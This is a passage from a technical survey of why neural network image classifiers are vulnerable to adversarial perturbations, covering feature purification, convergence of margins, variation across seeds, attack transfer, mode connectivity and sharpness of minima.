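If half the units are active and the data use half the dimensions, this is about 0.35, however long training lasts. A large gradient does not guarantee an adversarial example, because the gradient might change a short distance away. A second theorem therefore constructs a perturbation that flips the label. Its length is proportional to the score at $x$ and to $\sqrt{d/\ell}$, so when the score is modest, the perturbation is short compared with an input of length $\sqrt d$. This theorem requires $\ell\ge32(m-1)\log(m^2d)$, which in 10,000 dimensions limits the network to about 20 hidden units.

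Real images only approximately satisfy the assumption. Melamed and colleagues report that 95% of the variance lies in 153 directions for MNIST and 216 for CIFAR-10. The remaining variance produces some gradient in the other directions, a case the theorems do not cover.

In their setting, starting with smaller weights or penalizing the squared length of the weights makes the network more robust in the unused directions. Both change which perfect fit training reaches. The mechanism does not require non-convexity. Logistic regression, which is convex, also keeps its starting weights in every direction the data never use, because each update adds a combination of training inputs to the weight vector.

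### Feature purification

Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, trace fragility to small impurities in the features that hidden units learn. In their model of image data, an input is a sparse combination of perpendicular feature vectors plus noise,

$$x=\sum_{j=1}^{d}z_jM_j+\xi .$$

Only about $k$ of the $d$ coefficients $z_j$ are non-zero, and the label is the sign of a weighted sum $\sum_jw^*_jz_j$. A robust classifier can use units that each respond to one feature $M_j$ and ignore weak signals. Such a classifier withstands perturbations of length just below order $1/\sqrt k$, while perturbations of order $1/\sqrt d$ can fool any linear classifier.

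Ordinary training learns nearly the right features. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that many units end up close to

$$M_j+\Theta\!\left(\frac kd\right)\sum_{j'\ne j}w^*_{j'}M_{j'},$$

where $\Theta(k/d)$ means a number of order $k/d$. The second term, which they call a dense mixture, contains a little of every other feature. A natural input includes only a few features, with signs that mostly cancel, so the mixture barely responds. An attacker can add a little of every feature at once, all with the harmful sign. Ignoring constants, the mixture's response to such a perturbation is $\sqrt d$ times as strong as its response to a natural input of the same length, or 100 times in 10,000 dimensions.

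Dense mixtures build up because each gradient descent step depends only on the local effect of changing the weights. The direction $\sum_jw^*_jM_j$ is correlated with the label on average, so moving a unit's weights slightly along it lowers the loss at almost every step. With enough noise, a classifier that used only this direction would be nearly useless, but the weights still accumulate small amounts of it. Mixtures have almost no effect on natural inputs, so ordinary training does not remove them. They would accumulate even if every unit started as a pure feature.

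The resulting network labels nearly all clean inputs correctly, but small perturbations fool it on nearly all inputs. This happens even with unlimited training data, a penalty on large weights and extremely long training, so overfitting cannot be the cause. Adversarial training after ordinary training makes the network robust to perturbations of nearly the same size, though the weights change little in total relative to their size. Allen-Zhu and Li call this feature purification. They also saw signs of it in the deep network ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training raised accuracy under attack from 0% to more than 42%, while the learned features stayed similar to those from ordinary training. Accuracy on clean images fell from above 80% to above 65%.

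The proof simplifies training by fixing the outer weights and changing the biases on a preset schedule instead of by gradient descent. Allen-Zhu and Li consider both the bias of gradient descent and the sparse structure of the data necessary for the fragility. In their setting, the robust network is also a global minimum of the ordinary training objective, so gradient descent selects a fragile global minimum over a robust one. On some simpler data, such as well-behaved mixtures of Gaussian clusters with linear labels, ordinary training reaches the best possible robustness.

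### When gradient flow finds a robust network

Other theorems show that implicit bias can lead to robust networks. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, describe a result by Min and Vidal (2025) for shallow networks on clustered data. With a polynomial version of ReLU as the activation function, gradient flow finds a classifier with a guaranteed robustness margin of constant size. This margin is of the best possible order because the cluster centres are perpendicular unit vectors, which are only $\sqrt2$ apart.

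Frei and colleagues also allow perpendicular clusters, so the difference appears to come from the activation function. A simple calculation suggests why. Suppose a unit's response is $\max(0,u\cdot x)^p/\|u\|^{p-1}$, which is ordinary ReLU when $p=1$, and a network must output 1 at the centres of $k$ perpendicular clusters with the same label. A unit adds $|\alpha|\,\|u\|$ to the max-margin objective when it is rescaled to make that contribution as small as possible.

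In the max-margin problem, which minimises an objective, a single unit that points at the average of the centres has a value of $k^{p/2}$, because its direction matches each centre only partly. Separate units for the clusters contribute 1 each, or $k$ in total. For 25 clusters and $p=1$, the value is 5 for the averaging unit and 25 for the separate units, so the problem favours averaging. With $p=3$, the value is 125 for the averaging unit and still 25 for the separate units, so the problem favours separate features, which are the basis of the robust networks in the earlier examples. The training loss is non-convex in both cases. The calculation compares only two candidate networks and does not follow training, but it shows how the activation function can change which solution has the lower objective value.

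### Slow convergence to the best margin

Even when the limit is robust, gradient descent may approach it very slowly. Smorodinsky and colleagues proved this for one of the smallest possible networks,

$$f(x)=\max(0,w_1x+b_1)-\max(0,w_2x+b_2),$$

trained with the exponential loss on a positive example at $x=1$ and a negative one at $x=-1$. Once the loss is below 0.5, both points have the correct label, and gradient flow converges to a network with its decision boundary at 0. The margin is then 1, the largest possible. Gradient descent converges to the same solution for almost all starting weights in this region, but the gap between its margin and the best one shrinks only in proportion to $1/\ln t$, where $t$ is the number of steps.

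After an initial phase, each hidden unit responds to only one of the two examples. Every step then changes $w_1$ and $b_1$ by the same amount, so $w_1-b_1$ stays constant. For the second unit, $w_2+b_2$ stays constant in the same way. The boundary is at

$$x^*=\frac{b_2-b_1}{w_1-w_2}.$$

The numerator approaches a constant that depends on the starting weights and is almost never zero. The denominator keeps growing, but the amount each step adds shrinks exponentially as the score rises, so it grows only like $\ln t$. Going from a thousand steps to a million doubles $\ln t$ and so roughly halves the gap, and halving it again takes about a trillion steps in total.

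Suppose the weights start at $w_1=2.85$ and $w_2=-0.25$ with zero biases, and the step size is 0.3. The boundary starts at 0, where the margin is optimal. The first steps change the weaker unit more and push the boundary towards the positive example. The boundary is at about 0.18 after 1,000 steps and about 0.09 after a million, so the margin recovers only from 0.82 to 0.91 between those points.

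These margins are not small, so the result does not by itself explain why tiny perturbations fool image classifiers. It does show that a guarantee about the limit of training may be a poor guide to a network after a practical number of steps. The same caution applies to the theorems in which the limit is fragile. Smorodinsky and colleagues argue that larger networks are unlikely to converge faster, because the same slow dynamics can occur in part of one. However, they have proved the rate only for two units.

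They also ran 10,000 simulations with a standard random initialisation, and 2,368 reached a low loss. The others failed because at least one of the two weights started with the wrong sign, which can stop such a small network from fitting the data at all. The margin improves slowly even in the runs that succeed. In more than 10% of those, the numerator approaches a value of at least 1, so bringing the boundary within 0.01 of the best position would take more than $10^{40}$ steps.

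The $1/\ln t$ rate was already known for linear models, whose training loss is convex, so non-convexity does not cause it. For these models, normalised gradient descent, which scales each step according to the training loss, shrinks the gap in proportion to $1/t$. Smorodinsky and colleagues warn that in a ReLU network such large steps could overshoot or permanently switch units off, and that the faster methods may not share gradient descent's implicit bias.

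### Selection in convex problems

Gradient descent can also select a fragile classifier in logistic regression on separable data, where the loss is convex but many classifiers fit perfectly. Explaining fragility by selection therefore depends on there being many solutions, and non-convexity matters only by affecting which solutions are available and which of them training reaches.

Making the training problem convex can remove the robust solutions. Allen-Zhu and Li consider the neural tangent kernel, a linear approximation of a network around its starting weights, which has a convex training loss. For some sparse data in their model, every such kernel with a realistic number of units is wrong on at least about half of all inputs under attack, whatever its trained weights, because its random features are fixed and it cannot learn new ones. An adversarially trained ReLU network withstands far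 larger perturbations on the same data.

The two networks in Vardi and colleagues' example show how much robustness depends on the features. If we freeze the hidden units of either network and train only the outer weights, starting from zero, the training loss is convex. Each example activates only its own unit, so the outer weights all grow at the same rate, each taking the sign of its example's label, and training recovers the original network up to scale. Training therefore reaches the robust network when the hidden units have a bias of $-1$ and the fragile one when they have zero bias.

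## Whether separate minima of one network differ in robustness

Two training runs that differ only in their random seed usually end at different weights, because the seed determines the starting weights and the order of the training examples. Under adversarial training, accuracy under attack usually varies by less than a percentage point between seeds. If fragility depended mainly on which minimum a run reaches, some seeds would give robust networks and others fragile ones. Researchers have run fewer such comparisons for ordinary training. Networks trained that way from different seeds have margins of somewhat different sizes but share many of their weaknesses.

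### Seeds under ordinary training

Accuracy under attack is a poor way to compare ordinary networks, because it is often close to zero for all of them at commonly used perturbation sizes. Measuring accuracy at smaller perturbation sizes, or measuring the margin, is more informative.

Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small networks on MNIST with different seeds and stopped each one when its test accuracy reached 99.4%. They then ran a verifier on 100 test images. A verifier is a program that tries to prove that no change up to a given size alters the network's answer. For changes with a max-norm of up to 0.007, it certified 54.3% of images on average, with a standard deviation of 28.9 percentage points between seeds. The standard deviation of test accuracy was only 0.057 points.

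The difference in margins is probably much smaller than these figures suggest. The average share of certified images fell from 81.6% at a budget of 0.006 to 22.3% at 0.008, or about 30 points for each 0.001. A network whose margins were all 0.001 above average would score about 30 points higher at 0.007. By this rough estimate, the standard deviation between seeds corresponds to a difference in margin of about one-seventh. The verifier also had only five minutes per image, so some of the variation may reflect how easy each network is to verify.

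The differences between the MNIST networks do not depend on the choice of images. When Le and Cao split the 100 images into halves, the networks' scores on the two halves had a correlation of at least 0.97. They repeated the experiment on the task of detecting frost in photographs of Mars. The standard deviation between seeds was 5 to 12 points, and the correlation between halves fell as low as 0.31, so a network that scored better than the others on one half often did not on the other.

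Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, estimated margins directly by searching for the closest point on the decision boundary. They trained five ordinary and five adversarially trained networks on MNIST. The distance to the boundary varied less across seeds for the same image than across images for the same seed.

### Underspecification

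Networks with the same test accuracy can behave differently on unusual inputs. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that perform equally well on ordinary test data. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a deep image classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, changing only the random seed. They also fine-tuned a larger model, BiT, 30 times from the same pretrained weights. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets.

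| Test images | ResNet-50, 50 runs | BiT, 30 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Strong pixelation | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Strongly altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Strong motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Objects in unusual settings (ObjectNet) | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

Pixelation increased the variation between ResNet-50 runs more than twentyfold, and a run's accuracy on ordinary images barely predicted its accuracy on corrupted ones. On average, two ResNet-50 networks disagreed on 16% of ordinary images and 51% of ObjectNet images, so different seeds produce different functions.

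D'Amour and colleagues also distinguish underspecification from structural failure, in which the training task itself rewards the wrong behaviour. A structural failure should affect identically trained models in the same way, while underspecification should make them differ. Both seem to occur here, but the shared failure is much larger. Pixelation lowered average accuracy by 56 points, while the standard deviation between seeds was 2.4 points.

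None of these tests involved an attacker. Pixelation changes an image in the same way for every network, whereas an attacker looks for the change that works best against one network. Two networks can therefore differ in robustness to pixelation and still both have small margins.

### Seeds under adversarial training

Several papers on adversarial training report repeated runs. *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) and *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (2023) give results for the standard method on CIFAR-10. *Robustifying $\ell_\infty$ Adversarial Training to the Union of Perturbation Models* (2021) tests a variant meant to resist several kinds of perturbation. *Long-tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation* (2025) uses a version of CIFAR-100 in which some of the 100 classes have few examples. Standard deviations are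 in percentage points, and all accuracies under attack are for PGD or similar attacks.

| Source | Runs | Standard deviation, clean accuracy | Average accuracy under attack | Standard deviation under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness* | 5 | 0.34 | 45.67% | 0.27 |
| *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* | 5 | 0.08 | 52.6% | 0.18 |
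| *Robustifying $\ell_\infty$ Adversarial Training to the Union of Perturbation Models* | 4 | 0.27 | 43.1% | 0.61 |
| *Long-tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation* | 5 | 0.27 | 22.31% | 0.15 |

If a network independently had a 45.67% chance of classifying each of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images correctly under attack, chance alone would give a standard deviation of 0.50 percentage points in robust accuracy. The observed variation between seeds is about this size or smaller, so these seeds probably don't differ much in robustness. Four or five runs could still miss a rare exception.

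Changing the training objective has a much larger effect than changing the random seed. *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness* adds a term that encourages similar predictions on differently altered copies of an attacked image. This raised accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard combination of several attacks, from 40.71% to 48.87%, a gain of about 29 times the standard deviation between seeds.

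Adversarial training also makes the networks themselves more alike. *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022) compares networks by the input changes that leave their internal responses the same. Two networks with different starting weights shared more of these changes after adversarial training than after ordinary training.

### Attacks that transfer between networks

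An adversarial example transfers if it also fools a network other than the one the attacker used to make it. An attacker who doesn't know the target's weights can exploit this by training a substitute network and making examples with it to use against the target.

Gubri, Cordy and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient and Transferable Adversarial Examples from Bayesian Neural Networks*, built a substitute model from many weight settings they collected during training. On ImageNet, perturbations made for this substitute fooled separately trained target networks in up to 94% of cases. They also note that attacks on several networks at once typically transfer much better than attacks on one.

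A linear model suggests why attacks transfer better when they are computed on more networks. Suppose network $i$ has the input gradient $s+n_i$, where $s$ is shared by all networks, $n_i$ is specific to network $i$, and all these parts are perpendicular and equally long. A step along one network's gradient is then half as effective against a second network as an equally long step along the second network's own gradient. A step along the average gradient of 15 other networks is 68% as effective, because averaging shrinks the specific parts. A transferred attack therefore needs a budget of 2 times the target's margin with one substitute network, but only about 1.5 times with 15. Transfer rates can thus be high even if half of the squared length of each network's gradient comes from its specific part.

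Adversarial examples also transfer between networks with different architectures, which cannot be at the same minimum because they do not have the same set of weights. In *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (2025), the success rate of transferred PGD attacks ranged from 75% on AlexNet, an early image classifier, to 92% on a much newer network. Most other attacks succeeded in about 90% of cases on average.

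*Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of attacks in computer vision, treats high transferability as a sign of fundamental weaknesses rather than weaknesses of particular models. This is reasonable, but the strength of the evidence depends on the perturbation size allowed, because a perturbation much larger than two networks' margins can fool both even if their weakest directions differ.

*Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* (2019) argues that each network has its own vulnerable spots. It compares networks that had the same architecture but different starting weights and were about equally accurate and resistant to attack. The adversarial examples that one attack found for these networks were widely scattered. However, the plots show only two randomly chosen input dimensions, so they could easily miss a shared direction spread over thousands of pixels.

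Scattered adversarial examples are also compatible with shared weaknesses, because an attack can usually succeed in many directions. For ordinary CIFAR-10 networks, Paiton and colleagues found at least 50 perpendicular directions in which a barely visible change reached the decision boundary. Two networks could share most of these directions even if an attack found a different one in each network.

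Because adversarial examples transfer between networks, most weaknesses are unlikely to be peculiar to one minimum. Gradient descent could still reach the same kind of fragile solution in every run. In the setting of Vardi and colleagues, for example, one perturbation built from the training data works against every KKT point. Another explanation for transfer is that different networks all learn the same fragile but predictive features of the data.

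### Low-loss paths between minima

Drawings of a non-convex loss usually show separate valleys with ridges between them. One way to look for a ridge is to follow the straight line between two trained networks. *BUMP* (2026) gives the usual definition of the loss barrier between weights $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ with about the same loss:

$$\max_{0\le t\le1}L\big((1-t)\theta_A+t\theta_B\big)-\tfrac12\big(L(\theta_A)+L(\theta_B)\big).$$

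*Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) points out that there is often a high loss barrier halfway along the straight line between the weights of two independently trained networks. But in 2018 two groups found curved paths between such networks along which the loss stays low, a property called mode connectivity.

*Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape* (Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues, 2018) used a method from chemistry called the nudged elastic band. It places a chain of intermediate networks between two minima and moves them toward lower loss, while artificial springs keep them spread out.

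Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, trained the path itself. One version uses a quadratic Bézier curve, a smooth curve with fixed endpoints whose shape depends on a third set of weights $\theta$:

$$\phi_\theta(t)=(1-t)^2\theta_A+2t(1-t)\,\theta+t^2\theta_B .$$

Each training step picks a random $t$ between 0 and 1, computes the loss of the network at $\phi_\theta(t)$, and changes $\theta$ to reduce it. Over many steps, this lowers the average loss along the curve.

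The earlier one-unit example shows how a curve can avoid a loss barrier that a straight line crosses. On the straight line between the two perfect fits, $(\alpha,u)=(2,\tfrac12)$ and $(\tfrac12,2)$, the loss reaches 0.32. The Bézier curve with $\theta=(0.75,0.75)$ passes through $(1,1)$, where the loss is zero, and its loss never exceeds 0.0003.

In this example, the two endpoints compute the same function. Symmetry also explains some of the barriers between real networks, because corresponding hidden units can appear in a different order in each network. *BUMP* cites a 2023 result by Ainsworth and colleagues in which reordering the units of one network removed the barrier on the straight line to the other. *From Approximation Rates to Loss-Landscape Barrier Decay in Shallow ReLU Networks* (2026) mentions later work in which reordering was not enough, because the activity of the reordered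 networks still varied too little along the line and needed rescaling.

*Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity* (2025) describes a path between two ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 along which the training loss stays below 0.006.

Trained networks thus seem to lie in a connected region of low loss, at least in these experiments. This weakens the idea that an unlucky run gets stuck in the wrong valley. Very small networks can be exceptions, such as the two-weight linear network, which has two separate valleys. We can also infer little about the networks' margins from low loss along a path between them.

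### Robustness along the paths

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness*, measured robustness along Bézier curves connecting pairs of CIFAR-10 networks. They trained the curves with the ordinary cross-entropy loss. Each pair consisted of two ordinary networks, two adversarially trained networks, or one of each. They attacked nine networks along each curve with PGD, using a max-norm budget of 8/255, and measured the loss on the attacked images (the robust loss).

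The standard loss had no barrier in any of these cases, but the robust loss did. The barrier was higher when at least one endpoint was adversarially trained. On the path between two adversarially trained networks, the networks in the middle were less robust than either endpoint, although their standard loss was similar.

A barrier that appears in the robust loss but not in the standard loss shows that standard loss does not determine robustness, even within one connected region. Such a barrier cannot trap ordinary training, which never computes the robust loss. It could hinder adversarial training, but only if every curve between the two networks crossed it. Zhao and colleagues chose their curves without regard to robustness, so other curves might avoid the barrier.

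Zhao and colleagues therefore trained new curves on attacked images. The barrier disappeared between two adversarially trained networks and between two ordinary ones, but remained between an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one. They interpret this as a sign that an ordinary and an adversarially trained network are not connected in the robust loss. But they searched only curves with a single adjustable set of weights, so a more complicated path might avoid the barrier. In the model that Allen-Zhu and Li study, adversarial training does lead from an ordinary solution to a robust one.

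*Bridging Models to Defend* (2023) reports a similar failure between two networks, one adversarially trained against max-norm perturbations and the other against Euclidean ones. An ordinary low-loss path between them did not stay robust, and the paper proposes the same remedy of training the path on attacked images.

Zhao and colleagues also found that robust loss along the paths correlates strongly with the largest curvature of the loss with respect to the input. Their theoretical explanation is less convincing than the measurement. It assumes that the standard loss is constant along the path, and the proof needs this to hold for every nearby input as well. But then the loss on attacked inputs would also be constant, so there would be no barrier.

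### Seed, architecture and objective compared

Choosing different weights can make a network of fixed architecture far more robust with almost no loss of accuracy. On MNIST, Paiton and colleagues compared an ordinary network with 98.59% test accuracy and an adversarially trained one with 98.56%. Under perturbations of Euclidean length 2, accuracy fell to 1.77% for the ordinary network and 68.99% for the adversarially trained one. This difference came from the training objective, and none of the repeated-run experiments found a comparable difference between seeds.

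Architecture also mattered less than the training method in Paiton and colleagues' experiments. Two ordinary CIFAR-10 networks, a ResNet-50 and a much larger WideResNet, had similar distances to the decision boundary. Adversarial training increased both distances by much more than the difference between them. However, the experiments used only one seed of each CIFAR-10 model.

When architecture, data and objective are fixed, the minimum that a training run reaches seems to explain modest differences in margin and some of the differences in which perturbations fool the network. It does not explain why ordinary networks are fragile. The evidence for this conclusion is stronger for adversarial training than for ordinary training, where the best measurements come from small MNIST networks.

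Repeated runs also sample only the minima that one training algorithm tends to reach. If 50 runs all produced fragile networks, robust ones could still make up as much as 6% of that algorithm's outcomes, at 95% confidence. A different algorithm might reach robust minima much more often. Similarity between seeds is therefore evidence that the fragility isn't due to bad luck in training, but the algorithm could still be consistently biased towards fragile solutions.

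## Flat and sharp minima

One explanation for adversarial vulnerability is that training ends in a sharp minimum instead of a flat one, where small changes to the weights hardly raise the loss. Among adversarially trained networks, the more robust ones tend to have a flatter loss on attacked images. The link is much weaker for the loss on unaltered images. Multiplying a network's last layer by a constant can flatten that loss almost completely without moving the decision boundary.

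### Measures of sharpness

Researchers often measure sharpness with the Hessian. Its largest eigenvalue $\lambda_{\max}$ is the curvature in the steepest direction, and its trace is the sum of the curvatures in all directions. Yoo and Yoon (2025), in *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*, use a worst-case definition, the largest rise in the loss that a weight change of length at most $\gamma$ can cause:

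$$\max_{\|\Delta\|\le\gamma}L(\theta+\Delta)-L(\theta).$$

The gradient is zero at a minimum, so the worst weight change of small length $\gamma$ raises the loss by about $\tfrac12\lambda_{\max}\gamma^2$, where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian $H$. A random change of the same length in a network with $p$ weights raises the loss by about $\gamma^2\,\mathrm{Tr}(H)/(2p)$ on average. With a million weights, a largest eigenvalue of 100 and a trace of 1,000, the worst change raises the loss 100,000 times as much as the average one. Worst-case and average-case measures can therefore rank networks differently.

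Convex problems can have sharp minima too. The loss $(\theta x-y)^2$ is convex in the single weight $\theta$, and its curvature, $2x^2$, is large when the input $x$ is large. Even if sharp minima caused adversarial vulnerability, non-convexity would be a cause only if it led training to sharper minima.

### From input changes to weight changes

The case for flat minima starts from linear models, as Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, explain. If a model's score is $w\cdot x$, a change $r$ to the input has the same effect as a change $\Delta$ to the weights:

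$$w\cdot(x+r)=(w+\Delta)\cdot x,\qquad \Delta=\frac{w\cdot r}{\|x\|^2}\,x .$$

The length of $\Delta$ is at most $\|w\|\,\|r\|/\|x\|$, so a 1% change to the input corresponds to a weight change of 1% or less. If the loss on $x$ stays low for every weight change of up to 1%, it also stays low for every input change of up to 1%. For the logistic loss on one example, the two worst cases are equal:

$$\max_{\|\Delta\|\le\gamma\|w\|}\log\!\big(1+e^{-y(w+\Delta)\cdot x}\big)=\max_{\|r\|\le\gamma\|x\|}\log\!\big(1+e^{-y\,w\cdot(x+r)}\big).$$

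This equality applies to a single example, because $\Delta$ depends on $x$. An attacker chooses a different perturbation for each image, but sharpness measures how one weight change affects the average loss over all images. For $n$ perpendicular examples of equal length, a weight change that lowers all their scores equally can lower each by at most $1/\sqrt n$ as much as a change of the same size aimed at one example. With 10,000 examples, flatness under such weight changes of 1% would correspond to protection against input changes of only 0.01%.

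ReLU units cause a further problem. Take the function $\alpha\max(0,\,ux-1)$ with $\alpha=100$ and $u=1$, and a training example at $x=0.9$ with target 0. The unit is off, so the output is 0. Small changes to $\alpha$, $u$ or the bias leave it at 0, so every entry of the Hessian is zero and the minimum is perfectly flat by this measure. But moving the input from 0.9 to 1.1 switches the unit on and raises the output to 10. Increasing $u$ by the same 22% would also do this, but the effect cannot be predicted from the curvature at the minimum. Changing $\alpha$ alone would have no effect, because $\alpha$ multiplies zero.

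Yoo and Yoon prove a version of the correspondence for general networks. They show that a weight change of length at most

$$\max_x\left(\frac{\sigma^{x}_{\max}}{\sigma^{\theta}_{\min}}\right)\gamma$$

can reproduce any input change of length up to $\gamma$. Here $\sigma^x_{\max}$ is the fastest rate at which the outputs change with the input, and $\sigma^\theta_{\min}$ is the slowest rate at which they change with the weights. Yoo and Yoon conclude that stability in one space brings stability in the other. Their construction relies on a Taylor expansion, so it is only reliable where the network is close to linear. In the one-unit example, both rates are zero and the ratio is undefined.

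*Hessian-based Analysis of Large Batch Training and Robustness to Adversaries* (Yao, Gholami and colleagues, 2018) uses the squared error to show that a loss's curvature in the weights need not be related to its curvature in the input. The curvature of $(\theta x-y)^2$ is $2x^2$ in the weight $\theta$ and $2\theta^2$ in the input $x$, so the first depends only on the data and the second only on the weight. But multiplying each curvature by the square of its own variable gives $2\theta^2x^2$ in both cases. The two curvatures match for relative changes, so a useful measure of sharpness has to account for the size of the weights.

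### Changing sharpness without changing the network

The plain Hessian ignores the size of the weights, and Dinh and colleagues used this in 2017 to criticise measures of sharpness. Their argument relies on the rescaling symmetry of ReLU networks. Multiplying the weights and biases of one layer by a positive number $a$ and dividing the weights of the next layer by $a$ leaves the function and every robustness margin unchanged, but it changes the sharpness. For one unit trained on the example $x=1$ with target 1, the loss is $(\alpha u-1)^2$ near the solution $\alpha=u=1$. After rescaling, the weights are $\alpha=1/a$ and $u=a$, and the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian is

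$$\lambda_{\max}=2\left(a^2+\frac1{a^2}\right).$$

It is 4 for $a=1$, about 200 for $a=10$ and about 20,000 for $a=100$. Increasing $a$ can therefore make this minimum arbitrarily sharp without affecting an attacker's chances of success.

In *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021) rescaled an adversarially trained ResNet-18 whose largest Hessian eigenvalue was 1,990. Scaling the network up reduced the eigenvalue to 505 and scaling it down raised it to 7,936, but neither change affected the network's robustness.

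Measuring weight changes in proportion to the weights solves this particular problem. If $\theta^{(l)}$ denotes the weights of layer $l$, Stutz and colleagues allow only changes $\nu$ that satisfy

$$\|\nu^{(l)}\|\le\xi\,\|\theta^{(l)}\|\quad\text{for every layer }l .$$

In the one-unit example, the worst such change multiplies both weights by $1+\xi$. With $\xi=0.1$ the loss rises to $(1.1^2-1)^2\approx0.044$, whatever the value of $a$.

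Rescaling shows that a large Hessian eigenvalue cannot cause fragility on its own, but the two may still be correlated in networks that people train in practice. Yao and colleagues argue that arbitrary rescaling is not a concern when the model stays the same and only the training settings vary. This is reasonable, although training settings can also affect the size of the weights.

### Relative sharpness and confidence

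Walter and colleagues use a measure that accounts for weight size in the last layer. Let $h$ be the vector of features that the earlier layers compute, and let $W$ be the last layer's weight matrix, with one row per class. The softmax function turns the scores $Wh$ into class probabilities $p_j$, and the cross-entropy loss is $-\log p_y$ for the correct class $y$. Relative sharpness multiplies the trace of the Hessian with respect to $W$ by the squared size of $W$. For one example it has a closed form,

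$$\kappa=\|W\|^2\,\mathrm{Tr}(H)=\|W\|^2\,\|h\|^2\sum_jp_j(1-p_j).$$

The sum depends on the model's confidence, the probability it gives to its predicted class. With two classes and confidence $p$, the sum is $2p(1-p)$. This is 0.48 at 60% confidence and about 0.02 at 99%, so for weights and features of the same size, relative sharpness at 99% confidence is about one twenty-fourth of its value at 60%. The formula does not include the correct label, so a prediction with 99% confidence is equally flat whether it is right or wrong.

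This makes it possible to flatten a network after training. Multiplying $W$ by $s>1$ multiplies all the scores by $s$ (ignoring any bias), so their order stays the same and no predicted label changes. For a two-class prediction at 99% confidence, doubling $W$ raises the confidence to 99.99%. The doubling quadruples $\|W\|^2$, but it shrinks the confidence term so much that relative sharpness falls by a factor of about 24.

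Walter and colleagues applied this scaling to a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and attacked it with ten-step PGD at a max-norm budget of 8/255. The original network classified none of the attacked images correctly. With $s=100$, accuracy under attack rose to 93%, the same as on clean images. But adversarial examples made for the original network fooled the scaled versions every time. Scaling had only removed the gradients that PGD follows, an effect known as gradient masking.

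This experiment is direct evidence against the sharpness reading. The scaled networks are much flatter, but they assign the same labels, so their accuracy and margins are unchanged. A comparison with an adversarially trained ResNet-18 also counts against it. Walter and colleagues found that this network's loss stayed nearly constant over distances about 20 times as large as in the ordinary network, although they used a larger attack to measure it. Yet the Hessian traces were similar, at 1.0 for the adversarially trained network and 0.6 for the ordinary one, so the more robust network was, if anything, slightly sharper.

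#### What happens to sharpness during an attack

Walter and colleagues also measured relative sharpness at each step of a PGD attack. It rose quickly to a peak and then fell almost to zero, while the loss kept increasing. The peak occurs near the decision boundary, where the model is least certain and, for two classes, the term $2p(1-p)$ reaches its maximum at $p=0.5$. Beyond the boundary, the model becomes confident in the wrong label and the curvature disappears again. Walter and colleagues call this flat region the "uncanny valley" and found the same pattern in four earlier layers of a WideResNet.

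"Flat" here means only that the loss has little curvature. Walter and colleagues describe these regions as valleys where gradients nearly vanish, which is true if the loss uses the predicted label. If it uses the correct label, the slope of the cross-entropy loss with respect to that class's score is $p_y-1$, where $p_y$ is the probability the model gives that class. When $p_y$ is 1%, the slope is $-0.99$, close to its steepest possible value. The loss is nearly straight there, so it has little curvature but continues to rise.

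Low sharpness therefore does not indicate a correct prediction. Sharpness may still help to detect attacks. In a preliminary test on CIFAR-10, a single threshold on relative sharpness separated clean images from attacked ones with 92% accuracy.

### A robustness bound and its missing term

Walter and colleagues also tried to prove that flatness guarantees some local robustness. They apply the linear correspondence to the last layer, which acts linearly on the features $h$. Suppose an input change of length $\epsilon$ moves the features by at most $L\epsilon$, and the features always have length at least $c$. The last layer then responds as if its weights had changed by a fraction $t\le L\epsilon/c$. A Taylor expansion in $t$ gives

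$$\text{rise in loss}\;\le\;t\,\|W\|\,\|\nabla_W\ell\|+\frac{t^2}{2}\kappa+\text{a third-order term}.$$

At a minimum they set the gradient to zero, which leaves

$$\text{rise in loss}\;\le\;\frac{L^2\epsilon^2}{2c^2}\,\kappa+\frac{k\,m\,L^6\epsilon^3}{24\,c^3}$$

for $k$ classes and $m$ features. A smaller $\kappa$ allows a larger $\epsilon$ for the same rise in loss, but only up to a limit, because the last term does not depend on $\kappa$. For 10 classes, 512 features, $L=10$, $c=1$ and a permitted rise of 0.1, the limit is about 0.0008 for inputs of length at most 1. Walter and colleagues say that they did not intend the bound as a tight practical guarantee.

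In a September 2026 reply, *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, Opazo shows that the bound is wrong even as a loose one. Training reaches a minimum of the average loss, where the individual examples' gradients add up to zero. Each example's gradient can still be large, but the bound leaves out the first-order term for every example.

Opazo gives a counterexample with three training points, all with the input $x=1$. Two have label 1 and one has label 0, so the best possible model gives label 1 a probability of $\tfrac23$. A two-class model with weights $0$ and $\log2$ does this, so it is a global minimum. The gradient with respect to the weight for class 1 is $-\tfrac13$ for each example with label 1 and $\tfrac23$ for the example with label 0, so the gradients sum to zero although none of them is zero.

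Now move an input with label 1 from 1 to 0.99. Its loss rises by
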